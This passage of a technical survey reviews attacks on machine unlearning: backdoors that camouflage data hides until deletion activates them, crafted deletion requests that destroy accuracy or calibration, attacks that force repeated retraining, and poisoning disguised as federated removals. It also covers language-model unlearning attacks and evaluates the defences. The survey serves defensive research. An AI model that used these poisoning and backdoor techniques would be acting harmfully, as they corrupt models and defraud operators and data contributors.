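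*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) removes the need for similar data and a substitute model. Its camouflage consists of correctly labelled images that contain the trigger and a little random noise. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, the camouflage lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 17.7%. Exact retraining without the camouflage would produce the same kind of model as training with only the poison added, so it should restore the 100% rate.

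The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so most of the camouflage's effect probably comes from the correct labels. The method is simple but uses a lot of data, because ReVeil used five camouflage images for every poison image. For the patch trigger, the poison was 1% of the clean data and the camouflage another 5%. For WaNet, which warps the whole picture, the figures were 10% and 50%, amounts that few contributors could supply.

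### A backdoor from honest data

Liu, Wang and colleagues go further in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024). In one of their two attacks, the attacker contributes only unaltered images, and the deletion itself creates the backdoor.

This is possible because an approximate method such as gradient ascent changes the weights in a direction that depends on the deleted records. An attacker who knows the weights and the unlearning method can calculate the effect of deleting any set of their own images. The attacker therefore searches for a set $S$ to delete and a faint trigger $\tau$ that together minimise

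$$\alpha L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_S) + \beta L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta_S, \tau) + \gamma |S|$$

where $\theta_S$ are the weights after the deletion. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, the second makes it give the attacker's label to images with the trigger, and the third keeps the request small. To make the search practical, Liu and colleagues give each image a number between 0 and 1, adjust the numbers by following the gradient, and delete the images that end up above 0.5.

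An attacker supplied 10% of CIFAR-10 and then requested the deletion of images amounting to 2.1% of the training set. The attack then succeeded 72.3% of the time, and the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87.1%. When 60% of the deleted images were removed at other people's request, an attacker with 40% of the data still succeeded about 75% of the time.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the deletion, because a faint pattern designed for a particular network can cause many errors without any backdoor. Liu and colleagues compare their attack with random deletions and a random trigger, which succeeded about 2% of the time, but they don't report how often their optimised trigger works on the original model. They tested this attack only on approximate unlearning. Since it relies on predicting the weight change from the deleted images, exact retraining might stop it.

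Their other attack first plants a small amount of correctly labelled poison, then chooses deletions that strengthen its effect. This hides the backdoor less well than the other methods. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the trigger already worked 37.4% of the time before any deletion. The next table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10, with Liu and colleagues' attacks labelled "chosen deletions".

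| Attack | Knowledge needed | Data controlled | Unlearning method | Success before → after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Poison (ResNet-18) | Architecture and gradients | 0.6% poison, 0.6% camouflage | Retraining | At least 1 of 5 targets → 4 of 5 |
| BAU, single image | None of the model | 5 poison and 10 camouflage images | Retraining | 0% → 100% |
| BAU, white square | None of the model | 0.6% poison, 0.2% camouflage | Retraining | 0.5% → 77.7% |
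| Chosen deletions without poison | Weights and unlearning method | 10%, all unaltered | Gradient ascent | Not reported → 72.3% |
| Chosen deletions with poison | Weights and unlearning method | 10%, plus enough control to poison 1% | Gradient ascent | 37.4% → 58.4% |
| UBA-Inf | Substitute model and similar data | 1.2% poison, 0.4% camouflage | Retraining | 21.9% → 100% |
| ReVeil, patch trigger | None of the model | 1% poison, 5% camouflage | Retraining | 17.7% → 100% (from training without camouflage) |

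Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who held 40% of the training data but could only query the model, and so had to train an imitation of it. Without poison, their success rate ranged from 22.3% to 64.8%, depending on the architectures of the model and the imitation.

### What detectors missed before activation

An operator who checks a new model for backdoors may find nothing while the camouflage is in place. Zhang and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which looks for a label that an unusually small patch can produce. It flags a model whose anomaly score exceeds 2, and BAU's models averaged 1.06. They also tried randomized channel shuffling, which rearranges parts of the network and measures how its internal responses change. It was slightly worse than guessing at distinguishing BAU's models from clean ones.

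Huang and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and two other scanners on four image collections, and none detected UBA-Inf. But Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in their version of BAU on every collection. The difference probably lies in how well the camouflage worked. Their version of BAU had an attack success rate of 36.7% on CIFAR-10 before deletion, while Zhang and colleagues reported 0.5%. In a separate test of different mixtures of poison and camouflage, Huang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse usually missed the backdoor when the attack success rate was below about 30%.

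Searching the training data worked little better. Two filters, Spectre and ABL, found only about 10% of UBA-Inf's poison images, and a third, D-BR, found about 30% at best. Alam and colleagues report that ReVeil also evaded Neural Cleanse, as well as STRIP and Beatrix, which examine how a model responds to individual inputs.

The scanners have little to find at this stage because the backdoor rarely works. A clean result may accurately describe the current model, but it doesn't apply to the model that replaces it after the next deletion.

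### Scanning again after each deletion

Exact retraining without the camouflage produces an ordinary backdoored model, to which ordinary defences apply. Neural Cleanse easily detected UBA-Inf's patch trigger after the deletion request. Fine-tuning the retrained model on clean data reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 10.1%.

The attacker can respond with a better trigger. When Huang and colleagues used Narcissus, the pattern that resembles the target class, the backdoor passed all three scanners even after activation. Fine-tuning reduced its success rate only from 96.3% to 90.5%. BI-BAU removed most of Narcissus's effect in Zhu and colleagues' tests and might work here too, but Huang and colleagues did not test it.

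Repeated scanning also takes a lot of computation, because Neural Cleanse has to search for a trigger for every label and a service may receive deletion requests every day. Handling requests in batches reduces the number of scans. But the operator can't stop after one clean result, because BAU's success rate was still only about 5% when half the camouflage was gone.

Hidden Poison is harder to catch because it has no trigger for a scanner to find. As with Witches' Brew, someone has to notice the one misclassified image.

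### Screening the requests

The operator can also examine the records that someone wants to delete. Zhang and colleagues expect a model to be less certain about camouflage than about ordinary training images, because the poison teaches it a conflicting label. They measure uncertainty by

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. A prediction of 98% for one class and 2% for another scores 0.04, and a prediction of 60% and 40% scores 0.48. For BAU's white square, a randomly chosen camouflage image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 77% to 92% of the time, depending on the image collection. With five shards this fell to between 65% and 79%. In that case it works better to compare the shards' models, since only the model that trained on a camouflage image is likely to be confident about its label.

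UBA-Inf's camouflage is harder to recognise. When Huang and colleagues set the uncertainty test to refuse 10% of honest requests, UBA-Inf still had a 73.2% success rate on CIFAR-10 after retraining, compared with 42.3% for BAU. Comparing the models from three shards reduced UBA-Inf's success rate from 100% to 1.7% on traffic signs, but only from 100% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10.

Refusing one honest request in ten is hard to justify if people have a right to deletion. The refusals would also affect people whose records are unusual for the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest a milder response: accept a suspicious request and scan the model afterwards. Screening has fewer signs to detect when the attacker deletes honest data, because those images have neither a trigger nor a conflicting label.

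### Limiting what one contributor can supply

Limiting each person's share of the training data would make several of these attacks harder. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, whose attack without poison succeeded 72.3% of the time when the attacker held 10% of the data and 92.3% at 50%. They did not test smaller shares, and 10% is far more than an ordinary user of a large service would contribute.

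The other attacks need much less. A limit of 50 images per account would stop a single account from supplying the 600 images in the main Hidden Poison experiment, but one person with 12 accounts could still supply them. Such a limit therefore depends on the operator recognising accounts that belong to the same person. Even then, it would not stop BAU's attack on a single image, which needs at most 20 images.

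When a user asks to delete part of their data, the operator could also remove everything else from the same account. This would remove the poison along with the camouflage, but someone who only wanted to withdraw one photograph would lose the rest of their contribution. An attacker could evade this defence by supplying the poison from one account and the camouflage from another.

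## Deletion requests that damage a model or exhaust its operator

Attacks with camouflage samples require the attacker to plant data before training. An attacker who just wants to ruin a model may need only a deletion request, if the operator unlearns whatever the requester uploads. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on image classifiers. Requests to unlearn 100 or fewer images, altered so slightly that they still looked like ordinary training photographs, destroyed almost all of a classifier's accuracy.

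Unlearning methods assume that the forget set is part of the training set, $D_f \subset D$. Huang and colleagues studied forget sets that break this assumption. Gradient ascent can be run just as easily on an image that wasn't in the training set. Such an image contributed nothing to the weights, but the step still changes them.

### Searching for the most damaging request

The attacker starts with genuine training images, such as their own contributions, and alters the pixels but keeps the labels. If $X$ is the set of requested images and $U(\theta, X)$ are the weights after unlearning, the attacker maximises

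$$g(X) = L\big(U(\theta, X);\, D_r\big)$$

which is the loss on the retain set after the deletion. A well-trained model is confident and correct on its own training images, so their gradients are small and unlearning them does little harm. The attacker looks for pixel changes that make the gradient large and point it in a direction that raises the loss on everyone else's data.

With white-box access, the attacker can simulate the deletion, measure the loss on the retain set, and compute how each pixel affected it. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to raise the loss and repeats the simulation. A search of 1,000 steps took about 70 seconds of GPU time for CIFAR-10 and 13 to 29 minutes for ImageNet.

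Without the weights, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial. The attacker adds a random pattern $\Delta$ to the images in one trial and subtracts it in another:

$$\nabla g(X) \approx \frac{g(X+\Delta) - g(X-\Delta)}{2}\,\Delta$$

If adding the pattern does more damage than subtracting it, the search moves in the direction of $\Delta$. Huang and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but to compute $g$, the loss after unlearning, someone has to carry out a trial deletion for every version of the request and tell the attacker the resulting loss on the retain set. A search of 1,000 steps needs at least 2,000 such results, which no ordinary service would provide. More realistically, an outsider would train an imitation model and run the white-box search on that.

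### Accuracy after the attack

Huang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a larger network, ResNeXt-50, trained on ImageNet. They asked for the deletion of 10, 20, 50 or 100 images, with five random starting sets for each size. The operator used gradient ascent or one of two variants that add a term for the retain set. After honest requests of the same sizes, the CIFAR-10 classifier's test accuracy was 87% to 88%.

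In the worst cases, white-box attacks reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet. The corresponding figures for black-box attacks are 8.5% and 1.3%, but the 8.5% doesn't fit the paper's detailed results, in which the largest black-box fall on CIFAR-10 was 38 points. That would leave accuracy at about 50%. The table shows the average fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, with the best of the many search settings the attacker tried.

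| Images requested | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 | 23.7 |

The black-box search becomes less effective as the request grows because it has more pixels to adjust by trial and error. Attacks prepared on an imitation model also weaken with larger requests. Ten images prepared on another ResNet-18 lowered the real model's accuracy on the retain set by 48 points on average, but 100 images lowered it by only 4.

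Training on the retain set during unlearning gave no protection, as the worst white-box attacks still lowered accuracy on that set by 89 to 97 points. The attacker didn't need to know which of the three unlearning methods the operator used, since requests prepared for one worked almost as well on the others. The attacker could also target a single class and keep the accuracy loss on the other classes below 10 points.

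### Checking where the requested data came from

An operator that refuses to unlearn any image not in its training set could turn away honest people, whose copies of a photograph may differ slightly from the operator's, for instance because an app compressed them again. Huang and colleagues therefore tested six checks that measure the distance between an uploaded image and the stored ones, and reject the request if that distance exceeds a threshold. They simulated honest requests by re-saving training images as JPEGs of varying quality.

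| Check | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Average hash | Which parts of a shrunken copy are brighter than average |
| Difference hash | Which parts of a shrunken copy are brighter than their neighbours |
| Perceptual hash | The coarse pattern of light and dark |
| Wavelet hash | A similar coarse pattern, computed with a different transformation |
| LPIPS | How a trained neural network responds to the two images |
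| Pixel distance | The two images pixel by pixel |

When the attacker could alter the images freely, most checks scored the attack image as more suspicious than the honest copy over 70% of the time. Limiting the total pixel change weakened the attack only slightly, but it cut that rate to well below 50% for most checks. The attack images were now usually closer to the originals than the honest copies were, so no threshold could accept the honest copies and reject the attack.

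The four hashes fail because they are designed to recognise a picture despite small changes, and the attacker needs to make only small changes. Pixel distance is more sensitive, but compression can change an image more than the attack does. LPIPS was highly effective against the unlimited attack but performed worst of all against the limited one.

An operator is safer using the uploaded image only to find the closest stored image and unlearning that one, because the attacker's alterations then never reach the model. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* that requesters could instead give a record's index number. With either method, the attacker can still choose which genuine records to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. Unlearning the worst set raised the error rate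 on the retain set to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. To exploit this, an attacker would need the right to delete those images and a way to predict the effect of deleting them.

### Whether the attack reaches exact unlearning

An operator who retrains from scratch uses the request only to decide which records to leave out, so altering pixels has no effect and the attacker can again choose only among genuine records. Huang and colleagues tried 500 random choices for each size of forget set and found that exact unlearning became only slightly more vulnerable as the set grew. Cianfarani and Cohen's adaptive requester did much more damage to retrained models, but only by deleting over a third of the training data.

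Exact unlearning by subtraction is less safe. Huang and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with weights $w = \sum y_i x_i$, where each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. To forget a record, the operator subtracts $yx$, which gives exactly the weights that retraining would. The attacker submits $x + \varepsilon y\, w / \lVert w \rVert$ instead of $x$, a copy shifted by a small distance $\varepsilon$. After $m$ such requests the weights are

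$$w - \sum_{D_f} y\,x \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon m}{\lVert w \rVert}\, w$$

Suppose 10,000 records of length 1 produce weights of length 100, and the attacker shifts each requested record by 0.5. Each request then shortens the weights by an extra 0.5. After 200 requests the weights are close to zero, and a few more requests reverse their direction, so the classifier gets every remaining record wrong.

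The proof requires far more features than records, and its classifier would do poorly on new data. But the weakness also affects Cao and Yang's method of subtracting from stored counts, which is exact only if the operator subtracts the same record that was originally counted. An operator who subtracts whatever the requester uploads could end up with counts that match no data set.

### When the operator keeps no training data

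A company that hosts a model but doesn't hold the training data can't check a deletion request against the original data. Hu, Wang and colleagues study this case in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023). The host has the model and a test set, and contributors upload the data they want it to unlearn. The attacker aims for over-unlearning, in which the model loses more than the requested data contributed.

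Hu and colleagues propose two ways to do this using only the model's outputs. In one, the attacker blends an image from a different task into the image submitted for deletion, so that unlearning also weakens the model on that task. In the other, the attacker alters the image's pixels until it lies near the decision boundary, where two labels score almost equally.

The boundary matters partly because images there produce larger gradients. An ascent step lowers the correct label's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is that label's probability. This factor is 0.01 for a typical training image with $p = 0.99$ and 0.5 for an image at the boundary with $p = 0.5$, so the second image pushes the score 50 times as hard. The attacker doesn't need to simulate any deletions, but the method needs many more images than the search in *Unlearn and Burn*. Ma and colleagues report needing 2,000 altered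 images to badly damage one class of CIFAR-10.

The developer can protect the host by giving it a table of cryptographic hashes, one for each training file. Changing even one pixel of an image changes its hash, so the host can refuse altered images without holding the originals. But the host would also refuse an honest request from someone who has only a compressed copy.

### Deleting data that nobody has altered

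Ma and colleagues designed an attack that passes the hash check, because the attacker asks for the deletion of exactly what they contributed. The contribution is a small set of synthetic images that condenses the information in a much larger one. The attacker adjusts the synthetic images $M$ to minimise

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\varphi(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\varphi(m) \right\rVert^2$$

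where $T$ are the real images known to the attacker and $\varphi$ is a network's internal representation. The attacker averages this over many networks with different weights, so the result doesn't depend on the operator's model. These images help the model learn, so a filter that looks for harmful training data has little reason to remove them.

For CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues made ten synthetic images for each class, or 0.2% of the training set. The classifier's test accuracy was 89.5% before any deletion.

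| Unlearning method | Accuracy after deleting ordinary images | Accuracy after deleting condensed images |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac unlearning | 86% | 10.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| First-order update (gradients only) | 89.3% | 67.4% |
| Second-order update (gradients and curvature) | 89.6% | 57.5% |

The attacker in this test knew the whole training set, perhaps by colluding with the developer. When the attacker knew only a small part of it, deleting the condensed images still caused a drop of at least 10 points, and knowing 10% of the set was about as effective as knowing all of it. Ma and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows none of the training data and condenses a related public dataset instead.

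Retraining from scratch should defeat this attack, since the model can learn nearly everything in the condensed images from the other 49,900. Ma and colleagues list it only as an attack on approximate unlearning. They tuned the unlearning methods on ordinary images and used the same settings on the condensed ones, so part of the damage comes from steps that are too large for such informative images.

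An anonymous conference manuscript, *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, proposes planting several groups of records, each of which pushes the model's weights in a different direction when deleted. The attacker can then decide after training what the model should get wrong, and request deletion of the groups that cause that error. Three groups arranged as a triangle are enough to move a point anywhere in a plane. But by the same geometry, ten groups cover only nine dimensions, and a deep network has millions of weights, so the attacker has much coarser control than the promise of arbitrary targets suggests.

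### Copies that make an honest deletion look false

An attacker can also use deletion requests to damage the operator's reputation instead of the model. In *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker copies another person's records, contributes the copies and later asks for their deletion. The operator deletes the copies, but the originals are still in the training set. The attacker then tests the model, shows that it still behaves as if trained on the data, and accuses the operator of lying.

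Ye and colleagues tested this with a trigger in the data, much like the private backdoor that users can plant to check a deletion. After the operator retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch without the copies, the trigger still worked on 99.6% of the deleted images. Ye and colleagues had also put the trigger in the other person's images, which a real attacker would have to arrange, for example by contributing both sets from different accounts.

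The operator did exactly what the request required, although Ye and colleagues describe the result as a failure of retraining. The model learned the trigger from records that nobody had asked to delete. The check fails because it cannot show whose copy the model learned from. An operator who records which account supplied each image could point to the remaining copy, but this might reveal something about another contributor.

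Removing duplicates before training would prevent the dispute, so Ye and colleagues also designed copies that are hard to recognise. They trained a network to produce an image $x'$ from an original $x$ by minimising

$$\lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert_1 - \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_1$$

where $E$ extracts the features that a classifier would use. The copy then has nearly the same features as the original but different pixels.

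Copies can do more direct harm in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and a server combines their updates. A malicious participant can send the server's own model back each round instead of a real update. When the participant leaves and asks the server to unlearn everything it sent, the server removes nearly the whole model.

### Distorting a model's confidence

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, choose deletions that change how confident a model is about selected inputs but keep its labels the same. A service that publishes only labels could therefore pass every accuracy test even though its confidence scores had become useless. This matters where people act on those scores. If a clinic sends only uncertain scans to a doctor, no doctor will review an overconfident model's mistakes, while an underconfident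 model will send the doctor every scan.

To make the model underconfident, the attacker minimises the gap between the probability of the predicted label and that of the runner-up. The attack loss for an input $x$ with predicted label $\hat y$ is

$$\max\Big(p_{\hat y}(x) - \max_{c \ne \hat y} p_c(x),\; 0\Big)$$

The attacker selects which of the accessible training records to delete, without altering any data. They search for a set whose deletion moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. A second term keeps the resulting probabilities similar to those of ordinary inputs that are difficult for the model, so that they don't look suspicious.

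Qian and colleagues measured the damage by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, a model that gets 95 of 100 pictures right with 61% confidence in each answer has an error of 0.34. On CIFAR-10, an attack that combined overconfidence and underconfidence raised the error from 0.100 to 0.338, while random deletions left it at 0.100.

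Two existing defences against poisoning and altered inputs didn't stop the attack. Methods that correct a model's confidence did better. With isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy, the error after the attack was 0.206, still about twice its original value. An operator can detect such an attack by measuring calibration as well as accuracy after each deletion, but an average over all inputs could miss an attack that affects only a few.

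### Requests to language models

People who ask a language model's provider to delete information often supply text describing it, because neither side has a list of the training documents. The provider therefore has even less to check the request against. According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), Ren and co-workers showed in 2025 that attackers can use this text to link common, harmless words with unlearning, which makes the model's answers worse in general.

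Attackers may not need such preparation. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attacker who poses as an ordinary user and sends a rapid stream of requests, so that repeated updates make the model forget far more than requested. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning before answering, using requests meant to change both the reasoning and the answer. Honest requests can also do damage. *Confess What You Know* found that unlearning becomes unstable and general performance falls when the forget set contains things the model never knew.

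Strict checks on the supplied text would reject many honest requests, because few people can provide a perfect copy. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that unlearning still works when the text is incomplete or rewritten. It also warns that attackers could exploit this tolerance with low-quality requests, but doesn't test such an attack.

*From Anchors to Supervision* proposes that users name only the person or thing to forget and that the provider prepare the forget set itself. This removes the attacker's control over the wording, but it doesn't stop the proxy attack of Li and colleagues, in which every request names something the provider is willing to delete.

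### Using up the error budget

An operator who keeps the previous version of a model and tests each new one before release would notice a fall in accuracy from 88% to 4%, and could discard the damaged model. But the person who made the request may still have a right to deletion, and the safe way to honour it is to retrain. So an attacker who can't damage the model may still be able to make the operator pay for retraining.

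*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) presents an attack on certified removal that aims to make the operator retrain the model from scratch. The attack targets the method's error budget, which successive deletions use up, because the operator has to retrain whenever the budget runs out.

Suppose the budget is 1 and each ordinary deletion adds 0.01. The operator then has to retrain about once every 100 requests. An attacker who prepares records whose deletion adds 0.25 each can force retraining about once every four requests.

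An attacker can achieve such a large increase because the error grows faster than the change in the weights. After each deletion the operator updates the total $\beta$ by

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\, \lVert X \rVert \, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert \, \lVert X \Delta\theta \rVert$$

where $X$ contains the features of the remaining records, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, and $\gamma$ depends on the loss function. The change in the weights enters twice. A record whose deletion moves the weights five times as far in the same direction uses 25 times as much of the budget, enough to turn 0.01 into 0.25.

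The attacker contributes correctly labelled records, with features altered slightly to make this change as large as possible, and then requests their deletion one at a time. Marchant and colleagues tested logistic regression on four data sets. The table shows how many deletions the operator could process with the fast update before having to retrain.

| Data | Ordinary records | Attacker's records | Reduction |
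|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Smartphone sensor readings | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

At the rates for the digits 3 and 8, 500 deletions would force about 55 retrainings instead of three. The attack hardly affected the model's accuracy, so the operator would see nothing unusual until the requests arrived.

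In that test, the attacker could change each image by the equivalent of turning about 39 of its 784 pixels from black to white. When the limit was a tenth of that, the operator could process 72 deletions before retraining. With no limit, the number fell to 3.5, but the images no longer looked like digits. The attacker didn't need other people's records, because similar data from another source worked about as well. It led to retraining every 7.88 deletions, compared with 8.15 when the attacker had the records.

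### Defences against slow-down attacks

The operator could try to keep the attacker's records out of the training set. Marchant and colleagues consider this difficult because small alterations are hard to detect. A filter could reject every record with an unusually large influence on the model, but some legitimate records have a large influence too.

A model that depends less on individual records is harder to slow down. In the test with the digits 3 and 8, a tenfold increase in regularization, the penalty on large weights, raised the number of the attacker's deletions between retrainings from 8.15 to 512. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%. Marchant and colleagues emphasise that the attack still reduced the number of deletions by 69%, from 1,640 to 512. For an operator who pays for each retraining, the 512 deletions matter more than the 69% reduction, and losing 3 points of accuracy may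 be acceptable.

Some unlearning methods are immune to slowdown because each deletion takes the same amount of work whatever the record contains. These include exact updates for linear regression and for naive Bayes, the count-based type of classifier that Cao and Yang repaired. Approximate methods that always run for a fixed number of steps can't be slowed down either, but a record that is harder to remove might stay partly in the model.

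If the operator batches deletion requests, it retrains at most once per batch, whatever the unlearning method. With batches of 100, the attacker's 500 deletions could force at most five retrainings. The operator can't wait indefinitely to fill a batch, since European law requires erasure "without undue delay". Limiting requests per person would also help, but an attacker can open more accounts.

The burden this attack would place on a real operator is uncertain. Guo and colleagues could retrain one of their certified models in about two minutes, so 55 retrainings would take less than two hours. Retraining a large neural network takes far more computation, but such a network has no certified error budget to use up. The greater risk there is that an operator will retrain as a precaution whenever a request looks suspicious, which would let an attacker force retraining by sending such requests.

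## Unlearning carried out by the attacker

An attacker who relies on deletion requests needs an operator to carry them out. In federated learning, however, participants often do part of the unlearning, and anyone who holds a model's weights can run any unlearning method without an operator.

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to the participants, such as hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns only the change in the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model. Because the data never leaves the participants, the server can't check what it contains.

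### How a server removes a participant

A server cannot undo the influence of a participant who leaves by subtracting their stored updates, because other participants' later updates respond to them. Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0. In each round, an honest participant submits the update that would bring it to 0, a malicious one submits the update that would bring it to 8, and the server applies the average. The first updates are 0 and +8, so the model moves to 4. The second are −4 and +4, so the model stays at 4. The malicious participant has contributed half of 8 and half of 4, or 6 in total. Subtracting 6 leaves −2, but training with the honest participant alone would have given 0. The error comes from the honest participant's second update, which was correcting damage that the subtraction has already removed.

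Retraining avoids this problem but requires all the remaining participants to train again. Several methods use the stored history to reduce that work. FedEraser asks the remaining participants for new updates $u_{\text{new}}$ and gives each the length of the corresponding stored one:

$$u = \lVert u_{\text{old}} \rVert \, \frac{u_{\text{new}}}{\lVert u_{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

*FedRecover* (2022) uses the models and updates stored during training to estimate the updates needed for recovery. SIFU, a certified method, returns to a point in training where the departing participant had little influence, adds noise to hide the influence that remains and resumes training. The participant can instead do the unlearning itself, often by gradient ascent on the records it wants to withdraw, and send the server the resulting update.

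### Recovering from malicious participants

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, propose a repair called FAUN that needs only the last few updates from each malicious participant. The server averages these into $\bar u$, which approximates the direction in which that participant was pushing the model. It then uses a small set of clean data to find the addition $\delta$ that would make the push most harmful:

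$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta + \bar u + \delta;\, D_{\text{clean}})$$

The server averages $\bar u + \delta^*$ over the malicious participants and subtracts the result from the weights, while also applying new updates from the honest participants. After ten such rounds it continues with honest training alone. (The signs here follow the paper's description. Its printed equations would move the weights towards the higher loss.)

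In the main test, six of the 20 participants were malicious, and the model learned to classify handwritten digits over 200 rounds. One attack lowered the model's accuracy to 70.4%, and another planted a backdoor with a success rate of 99.8%. In the table, a membership inference score of 50% is no better than random guessing.

| Recovery method | Accuracy after the first attack | Membership inference | Remaining backdoor success | Time |
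|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 51.9% | 0.5% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 58.2% | 0.5% | 744–790 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 69.3% | 1.1% | 490 s |
| Crab, a faster variant of FedEraser | 93.6% | 57.9% | 0.8% | 338–376 s |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 406 s |

FedRecover and FedEraser took longer than retraining and gave worse results. FAUN was faster because it started from the damaged model and ran for 50 rounds instead of 200. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining, and reduced a backdoor's success rate from 88.2% to 1.3%.

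These results assume that the server has identified every malicious participant. Anyone it missed could keep sending poisoned updates during the repair. FAUN's use of only the last ten updates may be another weakness. A participant who planted a backdoor early and then behaved honestly for ten rounds before being caught would leave few useful updates to subtract. *FedRecover* leaves attackers who plan for detection and recovery to future work, and Zhao and colleagues report no test against such an attacker.

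According to *FedUP* (2025), malicious participants might also exploit the use of unlearning as a repair, triggering it repeatedly so that the model never finishes training.

### Poisoning disguised as a removal

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who uses a removal to change the model's output for one person. In the paper's example, competing banks train a credit-rating model together, and one bank wants the model to give a low rating to another bank's creditworthy customer.

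The attacking bank uses influence functions to find which of its own records most help the model classify the customer correctly, and selects a group of these with the same label. It then asks to unlearn certain features of those records, which turns each record $x$ into $x' = x - \delta$. The bank chooses $\delta$ so that $x'$ closely resembles the customer's record. It updates its own copy of the model with the altered records and sends the result to the server. The shared model has now learned from records that look like the customer's but have a different label, so the supposed unlearning is data poisoning.

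Chen and colleagues tested this with 10 or 20 participants, two of them malicious, and malicious unlearning requests covering 0.3% of the data. The table shows how often the target received a wrong label, averaged over two unlearning methods (FedEraser and KNOT) and four ways of combining updates. The last column shows the effect of a defence for participants with similar data.

| Data | Participants have similar data | Participants have dissimilar data | With the defence |
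|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 91% | 70% | 35% |
| Handwritten digits | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 84% | 58% |

The attack succeeded 55% of the time on a set of real credit records, the data closest to the example of the banks. It became weaker as more honest participants joined, and a single attacker among 20 succeeded only about 10% of the time on handwritten digits.

In the main results, the bank may also change each of its records by as much as the distance to the target's record, which is enough to turn it into an exact copy. When Chen and colleagues limited the change to 60% of that distance, success rates were between 60% and 90%. The attacker still has to know the target's features, which a competing bank may not know. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but a participant in ordinary federated learning receives the model's weights.

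### Why an honest removal looks like an attack

Suppose a hospital uses gradient ascent to withdraw the records $D_u$, sending an update that deliberately makes the model worse on those records. A hostile participant sends an update that makes the model worse on somebody else's records. The server receives only the updates, not the records it would need to distinguish them.

Testing the new model's accuracy doesn't reliably reveal an attack either. FedMUA lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a percentage point on average, and an honest hospital that withdraws its data on a rare disease could easily lower it more. Rules that limit the effect of outlying updates, such as taking the median of each weight instead of the mean, didn't stop the attack. With similar data, it still succeeded on at least 75% of targets under each rule.

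Chen and colleagues noticed that the attackers' updates were unusually large in the first rounds. Their defence detects such updates and shrinks them to a tenth of their size, which produced the lower success rates in the table. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison group only as normal participants, so it is unclear whether honest removals would also produce unusually large updates. If they do, the defence would shrink those updates too and leave much of the withdrawn data's influence in the model.

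Protecting the privacy of removals makes inspection harder still. Mohammadi, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2025), in *EFU*, worry about a server that notices a removal and ignores it. They use functional encryption, which lets the server decrypt only the combined result of a round and not any participant's update. The participant minimises

$$-L(\theta; D_u) + L(\theta; D_{\text{adv}}) + \sum_j \Omega_j (\theta_j - \tilde\theta_j)^2$$

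The first term is gradient ascent. The second trains the model on altered copies of the withdrawn records, $D_{\text{adv}}$, which keeps its internal representations stable. The last limits how far each weight $\theta_j$ moves from its old value $\tilde\theta_j$, with $\Omega_j$ setting the strength. The last two terms make the removal look like normal training. This disguise protects an honest participant from an uncooperative server, but Mohammadi and colleagues trust participants to carry out the unlearning correctly. A server that cannot see individual updates can't find and shrink the unusually large ones.

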